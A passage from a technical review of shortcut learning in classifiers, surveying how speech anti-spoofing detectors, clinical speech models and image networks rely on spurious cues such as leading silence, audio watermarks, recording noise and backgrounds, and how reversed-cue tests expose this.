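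The same problem affects the comparison between data sets. With four seconds of noise at the start of the spoofs, the RawBoost detector's relative increase in cost falls from 66-fold on the 2019 data to 67% on the 2021 data. It falls this far mainly because the detector already performed badly on the clean 2021 data, with a cost of 0.302. The absolute increase falls only from about 0.26 to 0.20, so the shortcut is still there.

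The direction of the change is better evidence for a silence shortcut. Padding made spoofs look more genuine, which fits training data in which genuine speech has longer silences. Padding with noise had almost the same effect as padding with zeros, so an unfamiliar run of zeros cannot be the main cause. On the 2021 data, adding silence to the start of only the spoofs raised the detection cost by about 0.17, while adding it to both classes lowered the cost by 0.06. Padding must therefore have helped the detector accept genuine speech. Rubio and colleagues explain that genuine recordings in the 2021 data lack much of the leading silence they had in training, and that padding partly restores it.

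The length of the padding is a possible weakness, and shorter padding would make the test cleaner. The detectors take inputs of 64,600 samples, or slightly over four seconds. If the padding is added before the recording is cut to this length, silence at the start would leave only 600 samples of the original audio, about 0.04 seconds. The results make this unlikely, since a detector with almost no speech could hardly achieve a cost of 0.26. Silence at the end leaves the opening speech in place, yet it still raises the RawBoost detector's cost to 0.18.

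Filtering is harder to interpret. Rubio and colleagues attribute its effect to lost evidence, because removing frequencies below 2 kHz from both classes made all five detectors perform worse. But a shortcut common to all the training sets could also explain why every detector got worse. The RawBoost detector may have withstood the filter best because the silences it relies on remain after filtering.

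The normalised cost of 1.83 after filtering does not prove a label flip, even though it is worse than the 1 that the better of two trivial policies, accepting everything or rejecting everything, would score. The cost is measured at a threshold fixed on clean data, so a general drop in the scores could produce it without reversing the ranking.

Noise had a much larger effect when the training data also included ASVspoof 5. At 5 decibels on both classes, the RawBoost detector's detection cost rose from 0.006 to 0.30, compared with 0.004 to 0.02 without the extra data. With the extra data, noise on the spoofs alone raised the cost only to about 0.015, so nearly all the increase came from rejecting noisy bona fide speech. Rubio and colleagues point out that the added data increase the differences in energy between the training classes. Noise hiding the evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation,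 because the detector trained without the extra data performed well under the same noise.

### Can a later edit change the core evidence?

The framework assumes that later edits can hide *Z* but cannot change it. This is true of a recording's history, but a detector has access only to the waveform, where hiding a trace may be no different in practice from removing it.

Later edits can also add such traces. A neural vocoder is a network that generates a waveform from a compact description of its sound. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created*, use vocoders to produce training spoofs without a full text-to-speech or voice-conversion system. Genuine speech that passes through a vocoder can acquire the traces of synthesis that a detector is supposed to find. If an experimenter applied a vocoder to bona fide test speech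 as the intervention, high error rates would not indicate a shortcut, because the detector would be responding to real synthesis in recordings still labeled "bona fide".

None of Shim and colleagues' five interventions resynthesises speech, but experimenters still need to check that enough core evidence remains after an intervention. A low EER in the fully treated condition confirms that it does. A high EER is less informative, because another detector might find evidence that this one missed.

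### Below-chance results from cross-validation

A classifier can also score below chance because of how researchers divide the data. In cross-validation, they split a data set into parts, hold out each part in turn, train on the rest and combine the test results. The method is common in brain imaging, where data are scarce.

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with an accuracy of 0%. A researcher wants to know whether brain activity differs between two conditions, A and B. There are four runs, each with one trial per condition. To stop the order of the trials from influencing the result, the researcher presents A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose that the condition has no effect on the brain, but activity is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second:

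| Run | Activity in A | Activity in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

The averages for A and B are equal, as the researcher intended. But when the researcher holds out run 1, the remaining runs average 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. The classifier learns that high activity means A, and misclassifies both trials in run 1. The same happens whichever run the researcher holds out.

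This is an unplanned reversed condition. High activity goes with A in two of the three training runs and with B in the held-out run, so the cue–label correlation is 1/3 in training and −1 in testing. The classifier uses a spurious cue, but the result gives no information about whether the brain distinguishes A from B.

The effect also appears in real data. Görgen and colleagues used brain scans from 17 people with six runs each, and counterbalanced the first and second trials across the runs. When they held out one run at a time, accuracies were significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they trained on two runs of each order and tested on the rest.

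Choosing the order at random for each run works less well. In the four-run example, accuracy averages 50% over all possible orders, but a single experiment gives 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 and 100% with probability 1/8.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that uneven class sizes in the training set can cause a similar reversal. Suppose a data set has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and the researcher holds out one at a time. The 99 training examples include 49 positives when the held-out example is positive and 50 when it is negative. A model that finds no useful signal tends to predict the average training label, so it gives slightly lower scores to the positive examples.

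On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, Austin and colleagues got an average of 0.23 with logistic regression. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48, because their predictions were pulled less towards the average label. Removing one random training example of the opposite class each time keeps the class sizes constant and eliminates the bias.

Attempts to remove a spurious cue can also push accuracy below chance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from brain scans and controlled for brain size by using regression to subtract the part of each measurement that brain size could explain. When they did this on the whole data set before cross-validation, accuracy sometimes fell significantly below chance.

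The subtraction can leave less correlation between the measurements and gender than chance alone would produce. If the overall correlation is close to zero, a positive correlation in the training part has to be offset by a negative one in the test part. The bias disappeared when Snoek and colleagues ran the regression separately within each round of cross-validation.

None of these mechanisms can explain the speech results, because the benchmark has a fixed split between training and test recordings. Researchers who run reversed tests on small data sets with cross-validation would have to rule these mechanisms out.

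### Chance and swapped labels

A classifier can score a low accuracy by luck on a small test set. With 20 test examples from two equally common classes, a classifier that guesses at random gets six or fewer right about 6% of the time. The speech benchmark is far too large for this, since the standard error of a 50% miss rate is about 0.6 percentage points if the recordings are independent.

A programming mistake is a more serious possibility. If the scoring program swaps the two classes, an EER of *e* becomes 1 − *e*, and an excellent detector appears to be almost always wrong. Görgen and colleagues recommend a positive control in which the researcher feeds the correct labels through the same analysis as if they were data. The accuracy should be 100%, and a result of 0% would reveal the swap.

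Other results from Sahidullah and colleagues are also evidence against a label swap. If the labels had been swapped in every condition, the matched EERs would also be near 100%, but with noise they are close to zero. If they had been swapped only in the reversed conditions, all the interventions would have been affected, yet AASIST with RawBoost has reversed EERs of about 2% with µ-law coding and 8–10% with loudness normalisation. With noise, the EER also rises gradually across the heat maps as the treated shares change, whereas swapped labels would cause a sudden jump.

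## Cases from audio: silence, watermarks and recording conditions

Data sets can contain spurious cues by accident. Companies that make speech generators increasingly add an inaudible watermark that software can use to identify a recording as synthetic. Human speech has no such watermark, so if a developer collects fake speech from these generators and genuine speech from elsewhere, the watermark will identify the class in the training data.

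### Watermarks in synthetic speech

Müller and Debus trained two copies of AASIST on the ASVspoof 2019 data. They trained the control on unmarked recordings. For the other copy, they marked every training spoof with PerTh, a watermark that the speech generator Chatterbox adds to its output by default, and left the bona fide speech unmarked. They also trimmed the silence at both ends of the recordings so that its length could not serve as a second cue, which makes the control's EERs higher than usual for this benchmark. The table gives averages over three training runs.

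| Watermark in the test data | Trained with watermarked spoofs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofs only (matched) | 0.7% | 10.7% |
| Neither class (removed) | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| Both classes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Bona fide only (reversed) | 74.6% | 16.4% |

Removing the watermark more than doubles the EER relative to the control, but the detector still performs better than chance, and the label flips only under the reversal. The control's EER varies by less than six points across the four rows, so training accounts for nearly all of the change in EER.

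The watermark can't be used to distinguish the classes in either of the two middle rows, yet the EERs in those rows differ widely. By the bell-curve formula, marking the spoofs lowers their scores by about 3.9 standard deviations, while marking the bona fide speech lowers its scores by only 2.3. Marking both classes therefore leaves the spoofs' scores further below those of the bona fide speech than marking neither does.

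At a fixed threshold, the watermark-trained detector accepted 80% of the unmarked spoofs as genuine and rejected 58% of the watermarked genuine recordings, compared with 37% and 0.3% for the control. Müller and Debus found the same pattern in two other architectures, nes2net and TCM-ADD. The watermark-trained versions had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% in the matched condition, 20.2% and 21.9% without the watermark, and 80.3% and 67.0% in the reversed condition. The controls' EERs stayed between 5.4% and 10.8% throughout.

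The watermark-trained AASIST also did worse than the control on data sets unrelated to the watermark. Its EER was 23.0% on the 2021 logical access data, compared with 14.3% for the control, and 27.4% on the public In-the-Wild collection, compared with 18.7%.

To see whether the problem exists outside the laboratory, Müller and Debus tested a commercial detector on watermarked genuine English speech, using 100 clips per watermark. With the PerTh watermark, the share of genuine clips that the detector called fake rose from 4% to 13%, an increase of only nine clips. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a substantial amount of speech with this watermark. With AudioSeal, the share rose to 7%, which could easily be chance. With WavMark, the detector called none of the genuine clips fake.

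The commercial detector caught nearly every fake, with or without a watermark. Müller and Debus attribute this to larger and more varied training data, from which it would also have learned real traces of synthesis. The result is a partial reversal measured on one class at a fixed threshold, so it shows some reliance on the cue but no label flip.

To fix this, Müller and Debus trained another AASIST model on the original training set plus a copy in which every recording, genuine or fake, carried the watermark. Half of the recordings in each class then had the watermark, so it no longer indicated the label. The table shows EERs on unwatermarked test data.

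| Test data | Control | Watermarked spoofs | Watermark on half of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 13.8% | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| In-the-Wild | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

After the repair, adding a watermark to genuine speech changed the share of rejected recordings by less than one percentage point. The repair requires knowing the cue and being able to apply it to any recording, which is seldom possible when the cue comes from a room or a microphone.

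### Clicks, tones and silence in ASVspoof 2017

The 2017 ASVspoof challenge was about replayed speech. In the first version of its data, some bona fide recordings began with a run of exact zeros, and Gaussian mixture models used these to classify them. The organisers released a corrected version. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, inspected the corrected recordings by eye and ear and found that several cues remained:

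| At the start of the training recordings | Bona fide | Spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| A burst or click | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| A telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% |

The tones came from the way the organisers made the spoofs. They joined many utterances together, with tones marking the boundaries, replayed the sequence, and cut it up again. Some cuts left part of a tone behind.

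Nearly half the spoofs contain a tone that no genuine recording has, so a detector could use it as a shortcut. But when Chettri and colleagues cut the tones out of development spoofs that their five detectors had correctly rejected, at most 2.2% of the decisions changed. They suggest that replaying speech leaves so many other traces that the tone adds little.

The clicks mattered more. Cutting the first 100 milliseconds from bona fide recordings that contained a click made the detectors reject 7% to 23% of those they had previously accepted. Cutting everything before and after the speech had a larger effect, raising the share of rejected bona fide recordings in the evaluation set by 22 to 40 percentage points.

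Those edits removed the cue from the class that normally has it. Chettri and colleagues also gave the cue to the other class by copying a click from a genuine recording to the start of spoofs, which raised the share of spoofs that the detectors accepted by 15 to 48 percentage points. They ran the two kinds of edit separately, so they have no EER for a full reversal, but their counts allow an estimate for the larger of two convolutional networks. If every recording the network already misclassified stayed misclassified, it would reject 51% of the trimmed bona fide recordings and accept 52% of the spoofs with clicks. Its EER would rise from 10.7% to about 51%, which is too close to chance to be a clear flip.

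Sturm had applied similar reasoning to music classifiers in 2014, with a test for systems that get the right answers from irrelevant cues. He called such a system a "horse", after Clever Hans. Chettri and colleagues cite work in which leading music classifiers relied on properties of the signal that listeners could not hear.

Chettri and colleagues then retrained their detectors on recordings with the non-speech trimmed from both ends. When the test recordings were also trimmed, the EERs on the evaluation set were between 14.6% and 19.3%, compared with 10.7% to 15.6% for the original detectors on untrimmed audio. Some of that increase may be due to lost evidence, since the background sound around the words can also carry traces of the replay.

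### Silence in ASVspoof 2019 and 2021

The 2019 data had a similar problem with the silence around the words. Müller and colleagues, whose test on silence length alone appears above, also removed the silence from ordinary detectors' inputs. They trained an LSTM, a network that processes a recording step by step, on the original data. Its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when they trimmed the silence from the evaluation recordings only.

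They also trained detectors with the silence trimmed from all the data:

| Detector | EER with silence | EER, trimmed in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| CNN | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 27.28% |
| RawNet2 | 3.61% | 15.50% |

The LSTM did about eight points worse when it was trained with silence and tested without it than when it was both trained and tested without it. The watermark results show the same kind of penalty, with 31.2% for the detector tested without its cue and 13.8% for the control.

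The development set would have given a developer little warning that the CNN relied on silence. Trimming the silence raised the CNN's EER on that set from 0.15% to only 0.68%, but more than tripled its EER on the evaluation set. The development spoofs come from the same systems as the training spoofs, so the CNN could recognise them by other cues.

Trimming removes both the length of the silence and its contents. Müller and colleagues partly separated the two effects by giving the first three detectors a random 2.4-second excerpt of each recording. An excerpt may still include some silence but does not reliably show how long it was. The EERs rose to between 19% and 25%, most of the way to the EERs for trimmed recordings. This suggests that the detectors had been using the length of the silence, although they also had less speech to work with.

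The organisers of the 2021 challenge tested for the cue themselves by including hidden subsets of the test data with the non-speech removed from both classes. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the top-ranked systems did worse on these subsets, especially on text-to-speech attacks. *ASVspoof 2021* explains that voice conversion keeps the long pauses of the speech it converts, while text-to-speech usually leaves them out.

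All these silence tests removed the cue. Rubio and colleagues came closer to reversing it by padding the spoofs with silence.

### How ASVspoof 5 responded

ASVspoof 5 evened out the silence at either end of the recordings and replaced speech recorded in a single chamber with crowdsourced speech. Wang and colleagues report far more speakers than in earlier editions and more varied acoustic conditions. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the evaluation set also puts both bona fide and spoofed speech through a range of codecs. The presence of compression should therefore not reveal the class.

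Researchers still use the older tests alongside ASVspoof 5. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) trains detectors on ASVspoof 5 and tests them on both its evaluation set and the hidden subsets of ASVspoof 2021.

The ASVspoof 5 training data may have introduced a different cue, the speaker's voice. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection*, used a speaker-recognition network to sort the training recordings into 32 clusters by voice. Most clusters contained only spoofs, and the bona fide speech fell into a few of the others. The 2019 training data had many more clusters containing both. A detector could therefore do well on the ASVspoof 5 training set by recognising voices.

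Clusters of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem, because the network may respond to the synthesis as well as to the voice. When Dao and colleagues looked at a single speaker, the genuine recordings formed one group, while the spoofs formed separate groups according to the system that made them. They suggest that each system has its own "model-voice". A model-voice is of little use for detecting fakes from new systems, but it is a product of synthesis, so it is neither clearly a core feature nor clearly a spurious one.

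Dao and colleagues trained a detector to discard information about the speaker and tested it on nine other data sets, without removing or reversing the voice cue in the test data. With all nine combined, the equal error rate fell from 13.67% to 11.37%. Limiting how much information one part of the network could pass on, without targeting the speaker, had nearly the same effect (11.83%). Combining the two methods lowered the rate to 10.15%. These results don't establish how much the original detector relied on voices.

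### Sounds that occur together

Outside anti-spoofing, many audio classifiers identify everyday sounds, which often occur together. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used these co-occurrences to build training data with realistic cues. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids, using clips from AudioSet Strong, a collection that precisely labels when each sound occurs.

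For each of these targets, they chose a second sound as context, such as female speech for liquids. In one version of the training data, every liquid clip also contained female speech and no other clip did. In a second version, no clip contained female speech. They tested each classifier on liquid clips with and without the speech, keeping the other classes' test clips the same.

The measure is balanced recall, which averages the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. Chance is 0.5. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, is how much more balanced recall fell for the classifier trained with the context than for the one trained without it.

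| Target and context | Trained with context: present → absent in test | Trained without context: present → absent in test | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 | 0.27 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 | 0.17 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 | 0.12 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 | 0.09 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 | 0.03 |

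The comparison with a classifier trained without the cue matters because the clips with and without the context are different recordings. Windy bird clips were easier even for the classifier trained without wind as a cue, which could account for nearly half of the fall in that row. Laughter made applause harder to recognise for the classifier trained without laughter as a cue, so the fall of 0.075 understates how much the classifier trained with it relied on laughter. Each class has only about 50 test clips, and the recalls have margins of error of about 0.06, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

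The clock had no detectable effect, although it accompanied every dog clip in training. Like the keypad tones in ASVspoof 2017, it was an almost perfect cue that the trained classifier seems not to have used.

Bolaños and colleagues removed the context but did not reverse it, which limited how far balanced recall could fall. Removing the speech from the liquid clips cannot change how the classifier labels the other clips, so the whole drop of 0.268 comes from the liquid half of the average, where recall fell by about 54 percentage points. Even if the classifier had missed every liquid clip, balanced recall would have stayed close to 0.5, as long as the classifier labelled most of the other clips correctly. A reversal would also put female speech into the dog, bird and car clips. A classifier that relied on the speech would then label those clips liquid, and balanced recall could fall towards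 zero.

### Naming an unknown cue

A reversed test needs a suspect, since the experimenter has to know which cue to move. The main aim of Bolaños and colleagues was to find cues that nobody has thought of. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide a clip into 100-millisecond segments and replace varying sets of them with zeros or noise. A second model, a random forest, learns which segments matter most to the classifier's output.
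2. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, what they hear in the remaining audio.
4. Have a language model reduce the descriptions of 30 clips per class to five recurring concepts that distinguish that class from the others. A concept counts only if at least three of the six audio models lead to it.

The method returned laughter, male speech and speaking as concepts for the classifiers that had learned to use them, but not for the classifiers trained without the context. It correctly returned no clock-related concept for dogs. For birds, it returned only "continuous sound" instead of wind, which Bolaños and colleagues counted as a failure.

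The first step had already worked on a planted cue in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025). It located coughs added to the training data of an emotion classifier, with an average AUC of 0.92. Coughs and laughter fill only part of a recording, but white noise or a watermark can run through all of it, so no segment stands out. The vague result for wind suggests that the method would struggle with such cues.

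A person also needs to check the method's output. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it listed "explosion" and "crowd noise". "Explosion" was probably a mistaken description of dense clapping. Crowd noise was a real feature of the data, as 21 of the 30 applause clips the method examined had labels related to crowds.

### Alzheimer's disease and the recording room

Medical data sets are prone to cues from recording conditions because patients and healthy volunteers often come from different places. Much of the research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech uses the Pitt corpus, in which people describe a drawing of a kitchen called "Cookie Theft". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, joined the silent parts of each recording and trained wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network,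 on these alone. It identified patients with 98.9% accuracy, slightly above the 97.2% it reached on the full recordings.

Two further tests point to the recording conditions. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices. It still identified the participants' diagnoses with 83.1% accuracy. On comparable recordings in Mandarin, accuracy was 64.1% for the interviewers' voices and 57.3% for silence.

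They then reduced the steady background noise in the Pitt recordings, evened out the volume, and repeated the training. Accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and to 82% on the full recordings. The result on the silences may be no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one recording per participant, from 168 patients and 99 healthy people, so a classifier that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. The cleaning should not have changed the length of the pauses, so pauses typical of the disease are unlikely to explain the original 98.9%.

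*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports a much weaker effect in recordings from the same corpus. On ADReSSo, a subset balanced by age and sex, classifiers that used only non-speech audio had a mean AUC of at most 0.66, even before the audio was cleaned. The two studies chose different recordings and detected silences differently. Liu and colleagues also retrained the whole speech network, while the ADReSSo classifiers used its output as a fixed input. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

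The same paper traces the cue to file formats. In ADReSSo, one of two MP3 bit-rate modes occurs only in recordings of healthy participants, and it leaves a trace between 14 and 16 kilohertz. This trace cannot explain the AUC, because the classifiers received audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which contains no frequencies above 8 kilohertz. They must have used something else that correlated with the diagnosis.

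In a second data set, from Chile, classifiers using only the non-speech parts of the recordings reached a mean AUC of up to 0.75. Ten of the 18 healthy participants' recordings used a codec that none of the 21 patients' recordings used. Noise reduction brought the AUC closer to chance only when the loudness was evened out first.

Neither Alzheimer's study reversed the cue. Liu and colleagues removed it from both the training and test data, while the ADReSSo and Chilean experiments only tested whether it was present. In *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*, Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026) have since turned the non-speech test into public software that flags a data set when the result is better than chance.

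### Follow-ups in clinical speech

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extended the silence test to five collections covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control in speech. They measured performance by weighted F1-score, which combines precision and recall for each class and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the dysarthria data, wav2vec 2.0 features scored 0.90 with silence alone and 0.87 with the full recordings. But on one of the Parkinson's collections, the scores were 0.46 with silence alone and 0.74 with the full recordings.

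Some of the high scores mean little. About 24% of the participants in the depression data are depressed, so a classifier that called everyone healthy would score about 0.66. Classifiers using only the silence scored between 0.66 and 0.74. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, and a fifth of them were held out, so its result depends on three people. Jouaiti and Ma say they cannot identify where the cues come from.

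In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ADReSSo and then added noise or echo to the recordings of both patients and healthy participants. In the most extreme comparison, noise changed 51% of the predictions, while echo changed 8%. These are changes in individual predictions, in either direction, and do not amount to a label flip.

The original recordings of the two groups did not differ significantly in noise, but they did differ in echo in the training data. Noise therefore had the larger effect even though it was not associated with the diagnosis. That effect looks more like general fragility than a learned shortcut, though Kopar and colleagues' measure of noise could have missed a subtler difference between the groups.

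Adding noise deliberately gives a clearer answer. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people and added a different background noise to each group, such as kitchen noise for one and living-room noise for the other. With the noise at a hundredth of the speech's power, a convolutional network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy test recordings but 54.1% on clean ones. When the noise was a hundred times weaker still, the two accuracies were closer, at 84.8% and 77.2%.

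*Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (Amiri, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four emotions, each paired with its own noise. With the noise at a tenth of the speech's power, accuracy was 94.4% on noisy recordings and 28.2% on clean ones, where guessing would give 25%. A classifier trained and tested on clean speech reached 59.3%. Both experiments removed the noise at test time rather than swapping it between classes.

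The 2026 experiment also casts doubt on noise reduction as a remedy. Amiri and colleagues ran the noisy recordings through two speech-enhancement systems before training. On test recordings cleaned by the same system, the classifiers reached 85.4% and 79.4%, far above the 59.3% possible with clean speech. The classifiers must still have been using traces of the original noise, or distortions that the enhancement added differently to each class.

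## Cases from vision: backgrounds, medical images and file formats

Few of the speech studies reversed a cue that had entered the data by accident. Cues are easier to reverse in images because an experimenter can generate or paste the same kind of object in front of any scene.

### Dog breeds on swapped backgrounds

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, all made with an image generator. Its "many-to-many" tasks match each pair of breeds with a pair of backgrounds. In the hardest version, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches or snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains or deserts. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time, so the cue–label correlation goes from 1 to −1.

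In the "one-to-one" tasks, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training set and 87% in another. In the remaining pictures, all the breeds share one background. At test time, every breed appears on a different background, usually one that belonged to another breed in training.

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The table gives their accuracy on the test pictures after ordinary training.

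| Task | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

On pictures with the training backgrounds, accuracy was 98–99%. With four breeds, guessing gives 25%, so no result falls below chance.

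For the many-to-many tasks, however, the four-class chance level of 25% is a misleading baseline. Over the whole training set, the background indicates which pair of breeds a dog belongs to, but not which of the two it is. A network that chose the pair at random and then always picked the right breed within it would score 50%. A network that used the background to choose the pair would score 0%. ResNet-18's 47.0% on the hard task is nearly twice the chance level, but the network may have chosen the pair no more accurately than random guessing would.

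The backgrounds seem to have caused the errors. In the hard one-to-one task, the most common mistake was labeling a dachshund as a labrador. The test dachshunds stood in snow, as did most of the labradors in the training images.

All three many-to-many tasks reverse the correlation completely, yet ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 53.1% to 83.8%. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by trial and have no theory of why some combinations of breed and background are harder. Neither network failed completely, possibly because both were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many dog breeds, and so started with features for telling dogs apart.

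### Rare combinations in Waterbirds and UrbanCars

Waterbirds, the most widely used benchmark for background cues, contains images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. The test set includes all four combinations of bird and background rather than only the reversed ones. Researchers score each combination separately and report the lowest accuracy, called worst-group accuracy.

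These group scores can still indicate how a classifier would perform on a reversed test set. Such a set would contain only the two rare combinations, so its accuracy would be the average of their scores if the classes were equally common. Lynch and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, so its accuracy under a full reversal would be at least 90.5%. A low worst-group score is harder to interpret because accuracy under a reversal could still be above chance. For example, a classifier with 40% on waterbirds over land and 90% on landbirds over water would score 65%.

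In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues extended this design to two cues. Each of their UrbanCars pictures shows a car in the middle, a background and a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. The two cues vary independently, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

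The next table converts the published accuracy gaps into accuracies. The "usual mix" weights each group by its share of the training data. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Training method | Usual mix | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| Groups equalised by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
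| Groups equalised by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Groups equalised by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

With standard training, neither cue alone outweighs the car, but together they flip the label. The bell-curve model roughly predicts this. If each cue shifts the scores by a fixed amount, the first three accuracies in the "standard" row imply an accuracy of about 35% with both cues reversed, compared with the measured 28.4%.

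The other rows show that suppressing one cue can make a network rely more on another, which is why Li and colleagues named their paper after Whac-A-Mole. To suppress the object cue, they equalised the number of training pictures for each combination of car and object. The network stopped relying on the object but relied much more on the background, so reversing the background alone now flipped the label. Equalising the groups by background had the opposite effect.

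This method discards about 90% of the training pictures, which might have left too few for the network to learn the shapes of the cars. But GroupDRO, which keeps every picture and changes only their weights, had a similar though smaller effect. When it used object labels alone, accuracy with a reversed background fell to 64.3%. The background still predicted the label 95% of the time, so a network could benefit from relying on it even when the object no longer helped.

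An ordinary augmentation can also make a network rely more on a spurious cue. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels, made the network rely less on the object and much more on the background. With both cues reversed, the network classified only one picture in ten correctly.

### Skin lesions

Doctors photograph skin lesions through a magnifier, and the images often contain artefacts. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven types by hand in 2,594 such images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches. In the original data, each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy.

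They then divided the images into "trap sets", strengthening the correlations between cue and label in the training set and reversing them in the test set, without altering any image. The cue occurs naturally, but the experimenter chooses how strongly it correlates with the label.

The 2020 paper does not list the resulting correlations. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, do so for a larger version with 12,360 training images. At the strongest setting, the correlations with the diagnosis are:

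| Artefact | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Rulers | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Gel borders | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink marks | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Hair | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.06 | −0.32 |

Five of the seven artefacts reverse direction as cues. Gel bubbles hardly change, and patches become a stronger cue in the same direction, so the trap is slightly easier than a full reversal would be. The strongest training correlation is far below the correlation of 1 in the noise experiment.

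In the 2020 experiment, ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.447 on the trap test and a larger network, Inceptionv4, had 0.526. Only ResNet-18 was below chance, by a small margin. For scores with normal distributions, an AUC of 0.447 corresponds to an EER of about 54%. A ResNet-50 in the 2022 experiment scored 0.58.

These networks had nevertheless learned something about lesions. On a separate collection of 872 images, the 2020 networks reached 0.722 and 0.785. In the 2022 experiment, a more direct test, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture. Without retraining, the ordinary network's AUC rose from 0.58 to more than 0.72. The lesion's surroundings or its apparent size must therefore have been shifting the scores in the wrong direction.

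### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray contains a lot of information about a patient besides disease. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on three data sets. They then tested whether a diagnostic network would use such an attribute as a shortcut.

For the sex experiment, they selected training patients so that sex and diagnosis matched perfectly. In the test set the two were unrelated, so the cue was uninformative but not reversed. For comparison, they trained a second network on a similar number of patients with no link between sex and diagnosis.

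| Data set and diagnosis | AUC, sex linked to diagnosis in training | AUC, no link in training |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital patients, heart failure | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.63 | 0.82 |

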